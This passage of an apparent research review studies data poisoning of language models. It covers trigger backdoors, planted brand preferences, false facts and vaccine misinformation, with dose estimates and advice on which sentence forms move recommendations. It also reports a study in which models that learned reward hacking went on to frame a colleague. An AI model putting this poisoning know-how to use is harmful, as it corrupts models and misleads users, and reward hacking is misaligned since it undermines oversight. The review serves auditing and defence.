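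All 100 comparisons seem to have shared the 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues list 105 saved models, one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training. Six of the settings were triggered attacks, which leaves one for the products and facts combined. If so, each comparison had an average of about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. At around 50 tokens per chat, that is 20,000 chats, with each of the 40 training questions appearing about 500 times.

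An attacker interested in a single pair of brands might therefore need much less than 0.1%. It is hard to say how much less, because each of the hundred sets of chats may have made the others more effective, as the biographies did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

The paper's abstract also gives a much lower figure, 0.001% of the whole corpus, but this is for the gibberish backdoor. Pretraining is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used only their most effective attack in the runs with lower doses and did not test the product and fact comparisons below 0.1%.

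### The 250-document backdoor

Souly and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack on a larger scale. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and trained 72 models in all.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They took a rise of 50 after the trigger to mean that the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model.

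Larger models learn from fewer exposures, so the number of documents needed might have stayed constant only because the effects of model size and corpus size cancelled out. Some of Souly and colleagues' other results are evidence against this. They trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and a given number of planted documents worked about equally well with either amount. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned an 8B chat model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. The model's size was the same throughout, so it can't have compensated for the extra data.

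A better explanation is that the extra text never mentioned the trigger, so it diluted the planted documents without contradicting them. In a brand comparison, the extra text would also contradict them, so there is no reason to expect 250 documents to be enough.

Even a backdoor depends on more than the number of planted documents. Souly and colleagues also resumed training a half-trained 6.9B model to plant a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The attack needed more planted documents when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on planted text, and documents in the same batch share one update. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

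They did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training. Some backdoors do, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a triggered attack on software agents succeeded more often in larger models.

### Vaccine misinformation

Medicine has plenty of competing evidence. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) worked with the Pile, a corpus in which most mentions of the medical terms they studied come from PubMed abstracts and papers. They had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 articles of harmful medical advice in the style of research papers, 5,000 for each targeted term, with an average length of 600 tokens.

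Their six poisoned 1.3B models trained on 31.4 billion tokens. The false articles supplied 0.5% or 1% of these (157 or 314 million tokens), enough to repeat 50,000 such articles about five or ten times. TechSpot reported that the models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects that the articles did not cover.

Alber and colleagues then looked for the smallest amount of planted text that would have an effect, this time using only articles about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their report that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The replacement tokens came from 2,000 articles. Only their 4B models trained on 100 billion tokens, so this result is presumably from one of those.

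The "4.8 percent increase" could be relative or in percentage points. TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers were incorrect at this dose. A relative increase of 4.8% would mean a rise from about 6.7% to 7%, which is too small to detect in the hundreds of passages that Alber and colleagues read. They more likely meant 4.8 percentage points, from a starting rate of between 2% and 3%.

This result measures text the models wrote, so in one respect it is more informative than a preference score. But the models were continuing short openings and had not yet been trained as assistants. Most of the ten openings also invited talk of harm, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "dangers" or "may cause". A neutral question to a finished chatbot might produce fewer harmful answers. The result also doesn't show how many documents any single claim would need, because the articles gave many kinds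 of bad advice and any harmful passage counted.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would not notice the poisoning.

Alber and colleagues also calculated that a similar attack on Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Both figures are twenty times those for their own model. The calculation assumes that the effect depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. If it depended on the number of planted articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough.

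### Three pairs of brands

Graf and colleagues varied both the size of the training corpus and the share of planted text in it, so their results can help decide between those assumptions. Their models had 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 40 tokens of web text per weight, or 2.6 to 52 billion tokens in total. At each size, planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the corpus.

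Each poisoned model was trained on texts about one pair of brands that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. One text, for example, contained a question about which planes pilots prefer to fly and the answer that they prefer Boeing. Each pair had only 40 texts, repeated as often as needed to reach the required share. In the main experiment, the texts were formatted as exchanges between a user and an assistant.

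Graf and colleagues report their results by the planted text's share of the corpus and do not compare models with equal amounts of planted text. Multiplying each share by the size of the corpus gives the number of planted tokens. The table lists some of the results, averaged over the three pairs, in order of that number. The number of texts assumes 50 tokens per text, and the last two columns show how far the preference score rose above that of a clean model of the same size.

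| Planted tokens | Planted texts, repeats included | Model | Poison share | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 520 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 260,000 | 5,200 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 5,700 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 10,400 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 12,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 52,000 | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
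| 2.8 million | 57,000 | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 104,000 | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 52 million | 1 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

### Number of tokens or share of the corpus

In the base models, the shift follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share of the corpus. At a share of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the 65M model to 11.2 in the 1.3B model, whose corpus was twenty times as large and so contained about twenty times as many planted tokens. Models with similar numbers of planted tokens had similar shifts despite very different shares. About 260,000 tokens moved the 65M model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved the 709M model by 11.1, although its corpus was eleven times as large.

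The match is imperfect, since the 150M model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, while the 1.3B model shifted by only 11.2 with 520,000. The larger model's corpus was nearly nine times the size, so dilution may have contributed. The difference could also be chance, since each pair had only 20 test questions.

The frequency model does not easily explain this result. Web text about Boeing and Airbus presumably grew with the corpus, so the 1.3B model's training data contained about twenty times as much competing evidence as the 65M model's. Under the frequency model, the shift should have followed the planted text's share.

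The larger models may have learned more from each exposure, which would have made up for the extra competing text. Model size and corpus size increased together in this experiment, so it can't separate their effects. In Souly and colleagues' runs with model size held fixed, a larger corpus did not protect a model from a backdoor, but there is no equivalent run for brands.

Another explanation is that the test for base models used the same format as the planted text. Few ordinary web pages about aircraft have labels for a user and an assistant, so the labels may have worked a little like a trigger, making the planted texts more relevant to the question than the rest of the corpus. Graf and colleagues also planted texts with plainer "Q" and "A" labels and with no labels. These shifted the base models by 17 to 20 points, so chat labels are not essential. But they tried these formats only at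 a 0.1% share, where almost any amount of planted text would have produced a shift of that size.

The score levels off at roughly 20 points above the clean model. From 2.6 million tokens upwards, every base model gained between 17.6 and 20.7 points, so those results do little to separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share of the training data. The evidence that the number matters comes mainly from the lower doses, all of which used the chat format.

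The preference may have levelled off because the same texts were repeated so often. At 52 million tokens, each of the 40 texts had appeared roughly 26,000 times, well past the point where the model could learn anything more from it. A campaign with thousands of differently worded texts might push the preference further, or reach the same level with fewer tokens.

### What instruction tuning leaves

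Graf and colleagues then put every model through instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations, none of which contained planted text. At 1.3B, the shift fell to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, and it was no larger in the model with 52 million planted tokens than in the one with 5.2 million. All 15 poisoned models in the main experiment still scored above their clean twins, so some effect probably survived. Differences of a point or two between the poisoned models are too small to interpret.

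Neither the amount of planted text nor its share of the corpus predicts these results well. With about 2.7 million planted tokens, the 65M model kept a shift of 7.4 points, while the 709M model kept 2.7 points. At a 0.1% share, instruction tuning left about 40% of the original shift in the 65M model and 14% in the 1.3B model. Some property of the larger models or their larger corpora made the planted preference less likely to carry over to the assistant.

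The format also mattered more at this stage. At 1.3B and a 0.1% share, the texts labelled "Q" and "A" left a shift of 2.2 points, while the unlabelled texts left none. A preference learned from ordinary prose may transfer less well to the conversations in which an assistant receives questions. In the smallest models, however, the unlabelled texts left the largest shift.

Zhang and colleagues' results look more favourable to the attacker, because their planted preferences had a consistent effect after two stages of post-training, in models of up to 7 billion weights. Their planted texts, amount of pretraining and post-training data differed from those of Graf and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used chat formats from five existing models, which might have made the learned preference less tied to one format. They also used 100 comparisons,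 whereas Graf and colleagues used one per model.

A base model that favors Boeing in 70% of tests is of little use to Boeing if the assistant built from it shows almost no preference. A shift of two or three points in the preference score also may not change the assistant's written recommendations.

### Adding false facts to a trained model

Experiments that continue training an existing model need far fewer documents, because little or no unrelated text dilutes them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model's belief rate, their measure of how far it accepted the false facts, was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and only 0.32 with 500.

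Most of the effect therefore came from the first 100 documents, and the next 400 added very little. A single document may have had almost no effect, because the untrained model might already have scored close to 0.08. The researchers concluded that using more than 100 documents did not help this model generalise.

That ceiling is low compared with Slocum and colleagues' results, in which training on 40,000 documents per claim firmly instilled plausible falsehoods. Their model was also much larger and their documents more direct, so the number of documents alone may not explain the difference.

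Churina and colleagues report the amount of false text as a proportion, but the size of their dataset allows a rough estimate of the number. The full dataset had 147,884 texts about 212 facts, or about 700 per fact. If the 52 facts they trained on averaged the same number, 10% false text meant about 70 false texts per fact, and 50% meant about 350. Unlike the documents in the Qwen3 experiment, these false texts competed directly with true ones.

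### The doses side by side

The experiments differ too much for a single ranking, but it helps to see each one's planted text alongside its measured effect. The figures per comparison or per fact for Zhang and colleagues and for Churina and colleagues are estimates.

| Experiment | Training | Planted text | Trigger | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600M–13B | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Yes | Gibberish after the trigger; post-training not tested |
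| Zhang and colleagues, backdoor | Pretraining, 604M–7B | 1 million tokens | Yes | Gibberish after the trigger, even after post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, comparisons | Pretraining, 604M–7B | 100 million tokens, about 1 million per comparison | No | Higher preference score after post-training |
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining, 4B | 2,000 articles, 1 million tokens | No | 4.8% more harmful text from a base model |
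| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining, 1.3B | 520,000 to 52 million tokens | No | +11.2 to +19.0 points in base models, +2.3 to +3.3 after instruction tuning |
| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining, 0.5B–7B | About 350 texts per fact, with as many true ones | No | Planted answer in 27–33% of replies |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued training of eight models | 1,000 statements per country | No | False capital preferred in at least 95.8% of direct tests |
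| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | Further training, 8B | 100 documents per fact | No | Belief rate of 0.28 |

The two lowest document counts for changing facts, 100 and 350, are not directly comparable to the 250 documents for a backdoor, even though the numbers are close. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents among billions of tokens of other text, while the false facts made up all or a large part of the new training data.

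In three experiments, about a million tokens per subject was enough for untriggered poisoning in pretraining to have a measurable effect. Zhang and colleagues used roughly that much per comparison, and Alber and colleagues used a similar amount for vaccines. In Graf and colleagues' 260M model, that amount moved the preference score by 15.1 points before instruction tuning. A million tokens is about 2,000 articles or 20,000 short comments, all of which would have to get past crawlers and filters.

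The largest corpus in these three experiments had about 105 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's V4 models were trained on about 300 times as many. If the effect depends on the number of planted tokens, a million could still be enough to shift the base model. If it depends on their share of the training data, the same attack would take about 300 million tokens, or 6 million comments.

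## Facts, opinions and rankings as targets

The experiments so far planted false capitals, brand preferences and bad medical advice. These targets differ in how much competing evidence exists and in what counts as success, which may explain part of the variation in dose.

| Kind of question | Example | Competing evidence | Successful shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Which is longer, the Nile or the Yangtze? | Text that gives the right answer, or facts from which it follows | The model writes the false answer |
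| Comparison with partial evidence | Which printer is more reliable, HP or Epson? | Tests, reviews and complaints that favour the other brand | The model recommends the planted brand more often than a clean baseline does |
| Opinion | Is a sugar tax a good policy? | Arguments for the other view, and evidence about the policy's effects | Written replies lean further to one side across many wordings |
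| Open ranking | What are the three best printer brands? | Text that recommends any other brand | The planted brand appears on the list more often, or higher up |

A tester can mark an answer about rivers right or wrong, and a clean model will usually get it right, so a planted error stands out. Which printer is best has no single correct answer, so the tester needs the clean model's answers as a baseline. On policy questions, the default answer is often a summary of both sides. Planted text could lead the model to give one side more space without endorsing it, and a score that compares two sentences might miss that change.

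An open ranking has the widest range of competing evidence. A forum post that praises Canon without mentioning HP is irrelevant to a comparison of HP and Epson, but it counts against HP's place in an open ranking.

### What a false claim collides with

The claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile conflicts with the published lengths of both rivers and with every list of the world's longest rivers. A model could learn the claim and still give lengths that contradict it. Sometimes the supporting figures change too. The poisoned model that ranked Texas below California also gave false areas for both states.

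Slocum and colleagues faced such conflicts when they planted the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which raises the question of whether a year on Earth would still be the same length. For each false claim, they wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, including its consequences, and generated their documents from that description.

A preference for HP printers needs much less support. Someone could know the price, speed and weight of every printer and still accept that HP printers are more reliable. A bad review doesn't refute that belief either, because one owner's printer can fail even if the brand is good.

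This suggests that changing a model's preference should take less planted text than making it state a false fact, if the same number of documents oppose each change. Zhang and colleagues shifted both kinds of answer but used only one dose, so their results don't test this.

### Facts implanted through synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues also tested how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Across the 24 false facts, models usually relied on the implanted fact in practical tasks like the oven code, unless the fact was absurd.

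Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce a reasoning model's use of the false facts. In one case, the reasoning included 350°F as common advice, but the model still settled on 450°F.

Less plausible facts took hold less completely. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, then trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. The classifiers identified most of the false facts, but they missed three of five invented events set before the end of the model's original training data and all of those set after it, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The later events had no competing evidence in the original training data, so they are close to a data void.

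False answers typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and adding more documents made the most difference for absurd facts. These amounts don't apply to pretraining, because documents about a single fact made up half of the new text.

When the number of documents was fixed, greater variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on related tasks. Someone who only wants to change a default answer may therefore need less variety than someone who wants the model to reason from the claim, at least when training a finished chat model.

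Implanting a fact can also damage other knowledge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones. Less concentrated training might not have this side effect.

### Opinions that change only on the surface

Slocum and colleagues tested factual claims and left values and opinions for later work. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) came closer to testing an opinion. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before anyone can test it. After this training, the model described reward hacking more favourably and defended that view in debate.

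The researchers next trained the model to reward hack. Models that learn this can start behaving badly in other ways, such as framing a colleague in a test scenario. The documents should have reduced this effect if the model had fully absorbed the view that reward hacking is acceptable, but it behaved worse than models that had learned to reward hack without them. During this training, adding a short instruction to the prompt presenting reward hacking as acceptable did prevent the wider bad behaviour.

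Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. For example, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views led models to express those views after the models learned to cheat.

A campaign to change a default answer may only need to change the model's stated opinion, not a deeper belief, but that opinion could still depend on the setting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model that appears to hold an implanted belief may be playing a role or responding to context. It would be sensible to test a planted opinion in several kinds of conversation, including ones where the user disagrees.

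### Stable favourites and changing lists

Chatbots already recommend some brands more than others, and planted text would have to displace those brands. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek assistants in March 2025. The questions reflected different kinds of user, such as people on a budget or concerned about the environment. On average, the option an assistant recommended most for a topic was among its top five recommendations in 70–76% of replies. Tesla appeared in roughly 90% of replies about electric cars, while the most recommended weekend destinations appeared in only 28–51%.

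*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), which covers 102 models and 42 product categories, reports that asking models to recommend a brand rather than name one changed their answers more than rewording the request did. Two rewordings of a request for a recommendation, tried on 14 of the models, left the most common brand unchanged in 34–36 of 39 categories. But models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

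Whole lists of recommendations are less stable than favourites. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.50–0.61 when they repeated a prompt exactly, and 0.29 when they changed it cosmetically, such as by replacing "best" with "top". These assistants could search the web, so different search results may have caused much of the change. The authors also work for a company in this market.

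Results also depend on the model tested. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) analysed 9,577 replies about 20 brands in six languages and found that the choice of model explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in consistency as the language did. An audit of one chatbot is therefore weak evidence about another.

### How far recommendations follow a brand's presence on the web

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, with web search off, for up to five brands in each of five categories, and compared the results with five measures of each brand's visibility. Google search interest correlated most strongly with a brand's prominence in the lists (0.63), followed by the amount of online conversation about the brand. Advertising spending, news coverage and Wikipedia views added little when the researchers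 considered all five measures together.

This fits the idea that models favour brands that people write about. But search interest is only a rough proxy for the amount of training text, and good products could attract both searches and recommendations.

Some large brands never appeared, including Craftsman among cordless drills and L.L.Bean among hiking jackets. The models had learned about both, and when prompts used language from the brands' marketing, Craftsman appeared on 81% of lists and L.L.Bean on 89%. A brand can therefore be written about often without being strongly linked to the ordinary question.

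Parikh found a similar distinction in base models. One model usually completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox, but most often completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome. Planted and competing documents are probably both more relevant to a recommendation when they give advice than when they merely mention a brand.

Post-training can also change which brands a model recommends without using text about those brands. Parikh studied three series of open models during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more probable. This training raised the probability of the brands that models tend to pick, relative to the ones they tend to name, by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet a search of 260,000 pairs used for one series, looking for recommendation requests in the relevant categories, found only three preferred replies that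 named the picked brand first. Parikh suspects that the shift came from the preferences of the models that graded the replies.

All three series came from one laboratory, but the result suggests that text planted by an attacker may make a brand a candidate for recommendation during pretraining, and that post-training may then favour a different brand.

### From a pairwise win to a place on a list

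Planted text raised the preference score from 52% to 63% in one of Graf and colleagues' base models, which has 709 million weights. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of brands, so the increase amounts to about seven more wins out of 60. But if HP ranks 15th of thirty brands and Epson 14th, planted text that only puts HP ahead of Epson does not change a list of the top three.

A more generous calculation assumes that the planted text helps the product against every other brand. Give each ordinary rival a strength of 1 and the product a strength of s, so that

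chance of beating an ordinary rival = s ÷ (s + 1)

If we treat the two scores as chances of winning, s rises from 1.08 to 1.70. The table gives the product's chance of appearing on a list of three, assuming the model fills the list one place at a time and picks each of the remaining brands with probability proportional to its strength.

| Field of thirty | Chance at 52% | Chance at 63% | Pairwise score needed for a 50% chance |
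|---|---|---|---|
| The product and 29 ordinary rivals | 11% | 16% | 88% |
| The product, 26 ordinary rivals and three leaders, each 20 times as strong as a rival | 5% | 7% | 95% |

In the second field, which is closer to a market with famous brands, the product would still be missing from 93% of lists. If the model always wrote the most probable list, the product would never appear. Instruction tuning also reduced the measured shift, leaving the poisoned model at 55.0% and the matching clean model at 53.5%. In the first field, that difference would raise the product's chance of making the list from 11.4% to 12.0%.

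A study of rankings should therefore measure positions on lists directly. Malthouse and colleagues repeated each request 40 times per model and calculated how often each brand appeared. They also averaged 1 ÷ rank over all the lists, so first place scored 1, third place scored a third and an absence scored zero. This average distinguished between five drill brands that all appeared on every list.

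A brand that a model recommends may still not get the sale. In Parikh's conversations, the brand that a model usually named was among its recommendations 83% of the time but was its final pick only 31% of the time.

### Well-known brands and cautious replies

Preferences may collide with few other facts, but popular brands have an enormous number of reviews for planted text to outweigh.

Familiarity gives established brands a further advantage over invented ones. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models descriptions of ten products that were identical except for the brand name. One brand was real and nine were invented, and the models recommended the real one in all 670 trials. In head-to-head tests, however, a customer rating less than 0.1 stars higher was enough for the invented brand to win half the time. The brand names and ratings were all in the prompt, so the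 experiment doesn't measure how much training text it takes to change a preference. It suggests that a brand preference in the weights may matter little when the user or a search engine supplies ratings.

Many replies also name no brand. This happened in 58% of replies when Parikh asked models which brand they would pick, without requiring a name-only answer. A reply such as "it depends on your needs" is unlikely to reveal a planted preference, though the user can press for an answer. When Parikh asked for a recommendation first and then for a pick, only 17% of the final replies did not commit to one brand.

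A campaign could instead target the needs that the answer depends on. Craftsman was absent when Malthouse and colleagues asked only for a cordless drill, but appeared on 35% of lists when the prompts described a particular user and what the drill was for. A narrow question such as "what is the best printer for thick envelopes?" has less competing evidence, and the model has less reason to answer cautiously because the user has already stated the need.

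## Why sentence direction matters for product recommendations

Someone who asks a chatbot for the best printer for thick envelopes needs it to name a brand. Text that praises a brand often starts with the name, so a model may learn to continue "HP printers" with "handle thick envelopes well" without becoming more likely to produce "HP" when a user asks for a printer that handles thick envelopes. This failure is called the *reversal curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

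### Invented celebrities and famous parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described and named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 people, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

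| Order in the training text | Correct when the question used the same order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description it had only seen after a name, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one. Larger models did no better, and adding facts about other people in both orders didn't help. Varied wording can make a claim easier to retrieve, but here every paraphrase kept the original order.

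"The Reversal Curse" also reports that GPT-4, when asked to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, succeeded 79% of the time. Given those parents' names and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is probably because few web pages introduce Tom Cruise through his mother, although nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4's training data.

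### Why next-token training has a direction

Since a model learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones, training on "Brand X makes good kettles" raises

p("good kettles" | "Brand X makes")

while a buyer's question depends on

p("Brand X" | "Which kettle should I buy?")

A sentence that mentions Brand X before kettles doesn't directly train the model's probability of naming Brand X after a mention of kettles. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains this for the general case. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the weight update may add information about kettles to the model's representation of Brand X. The update need not add information about Brand X to the representation of kettles.

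Wang and Sun (2025) found in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that the standard architecture can learn to reverse facts. They represented each entity with a single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens, and trained models on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. When tested on the reverse of the one-direction facts, the models usually ranked the right answer at or near the top. They suspect that with ordinary names, a model represents an entity differently when its name is in the input than when the model has to predict it. They also suspect that learning about one name interferes with learning about similar names.

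In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a model on sentences that each followed a copy with some words hidden, so that it could use later words to predict earlier ones. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. Accuracy fell back to zero if they never hid the name that the question would later ask for, so the training had to include predicting that name. In the model's internal state, the two directions also looked like separate entries rather than a single fact usable both ways.

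One of their datasets resembles brand comparisons. It contained statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and 40% of the statements also appeared in reverse. After ordinary next-token training, the model still scored close to 0% on the reverse of the remaining statements.

### Five sentences about a kettle

Applied to products, these findings suggest that sentences with the same message train a model for different questions.

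| Planted sentence | What it trains the model to predict | Question it trains |
|---|---|---|
| "Brand X makes good kettles." | Praise, after the brand name | "What is Brand X like?" |
| "Brand X kettles last longer than Brand Y's." | A favourable comparison, after the brand name | "How do Brand X kettles compare with others?" |
| "Which is better, a Brand X or a Brand Y kettle? Brand X." | Brand X, after both names | "Brand X or Brand Y?" |
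| "The kettle I'd recommend is Brand X." | Brand X, after a request or offer of advice | "Which kettle should I buy?" |
| "Our water is very hard, so we bought a kettle from Brand X." | Brand X, after a particular need | "Which kettle is best for hard water?" |

The first two sentences are *brand-first* and the last two are *category-first*. The second sentence may even help the rival slightly, because it trains the model to produce Brand Y's name after text about kettles.

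The third sentence falls between the two types. It trains the model to produce Brand X, but only after a question that includes both brand names, and a buyer's open question includes neither.

Parikh found a gap in base models between advice sentences and "well-known brand" sentences for other products as well as web browsers. The advice wording raised the share of the brand that chatbots usually recommend in 7 to 10 of 16 product categories, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one. Parikh planted no text, so these results don't show how many category-first sentences it takes to change a recommendation.

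### Where the name first appears

The model predicts a brand name from everything before it on the page, so looking only at the word order within a sentence can mislead. When "Brand X makes good kettles" opens a manufacturer's page, the brand comes before any mention of kettles. Under the headline "Which kettle should you buy?", the same sentence trains the model to produce "Brand X" after a buyer's question.

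The best evidence that the earlier text matters comes from a second study by Allen-Zhu and Li, *Knowledge Manipulation* (2023), which trained models from scratch on their biographies of 100,000 invented people. It tested *inverse search*, or finding a person from facts about them. In the easiest version, the question gave all of someone's details and asked only for a first name. After training on such questions about half the people, the models still had near-zero accuracy on the other half. Using larger models and fifty times as many people made no difference.

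Accuracy rose only when some of the details came before the first appearance of the name. It stayed near zero for five differently worded biographies with shuffled sentences. Every sentence in them began with the full name, so from the second sentence on, the name did follow some of the person's details. Accuracy probably stayed low because the model could copy the name from the first sentence and didn't need to learn to retrieve it from the details.

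If brands work the same way, repeating "Brand X" throughout a product page would do little to make a model name the brand in answer to open questions, because the name already appears in the title. A forum thread that starts with someone asking for a kettle and only then mentions Brand X would be much more useful to the company. *RECALL* (2025) reports a partial exception, in which repeated sequences in pretraining text can let a model recover earlier tokens from later ones.

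### How much of the curse remains

Current models do much better on reversed questions than these experiments might suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by having it complete the fact in its original passage, then asked about it in both directions. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked in the article's order and 74% in reverse, without reasoning before its reply. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

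A nine-point gap is far smaller than the drop to zero for invented people, probably because other web pages state many of these facts in the opposite order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even trillions of tokens don't remove the problem, because a few facts are very common in text and most are rare. A famous kettle brand probably appears in every kind of sentence, while an obscure one may appear almost only on pages that start with its name.

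Reasoning could make brand-first text more useful to an attacker. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that when models reason about simple factual questions, they often bring up related facts before answering. A chatbot asked for a kettle might first list the brands it associates with kettles, then recall what it has learned about each. Brand-first text praising Brand X could then affect the final choice, but only if something else had put Brand X on the list.

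The reversal curse mostly disappears when the relevant text is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that a model given "A is B" in its prompt could work out the reverse. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) also found that models can use information more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning, although fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a fact that belonged to a larger body of related knowledge. A brand-first page can therefore support a recommendation when a chatbot retrieves it by web search, even if training on that page would barely affect the recommendation. But chatbots don't always search when they can. Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend and then pick a brand in 42 categories, and it never used the web search available to it.

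Developers can also change the training. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on facts about invented couples without reversing any of them. They added statements that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and accuracy on reversed questions rose from almost zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names, so this method might work better for brand names with fewer tokens.

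Any such remedy would make sincere product reviews more useful for recommendations, and planted ones too.

### Tests that supply the names

A pairwise test doesn't require the model to come up with a brand, which can change the result completely. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities. They then gave the models descriptions and asked for the names, either as an open question or with four names to choose from.

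| Order in the training text | Score on open questions | Correct with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

After name-first training, the models could recognise a name among four options even though they almost never produced it on their own. Models given description-first training could produce the name, but when it was one of four options, they did no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

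Lin and colleagues attribute the second result to the models' tendency to start from names. When they told the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with one of the names on offer. Models that had only learned to recall names from descriptions couldn't recall the right description from a name. One model attached the description of the composer Uriah Hawthorne to another name on the list and chose that name.

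Both Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used a preference score that resembles the test with options, because the tester supplies both brands. Every planted question that Graf and colleagues published also named both brands, as in "For cargo airlines, is Boeing the better manufacturer compared to Airbus?". These scores could therefore overstate the effect on the answer a user gets to an open question.

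A pairwise score could also understate a campaign's effect. Sentences like "The kettle I'd recommend is Brand X" might change open recommendations while barely changing the pairwise score. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models, and their tests differ from the preference score in other ways, so the size of either error is unknown. An auditor should ask both open and pairwise questions.

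### Effect on the dose

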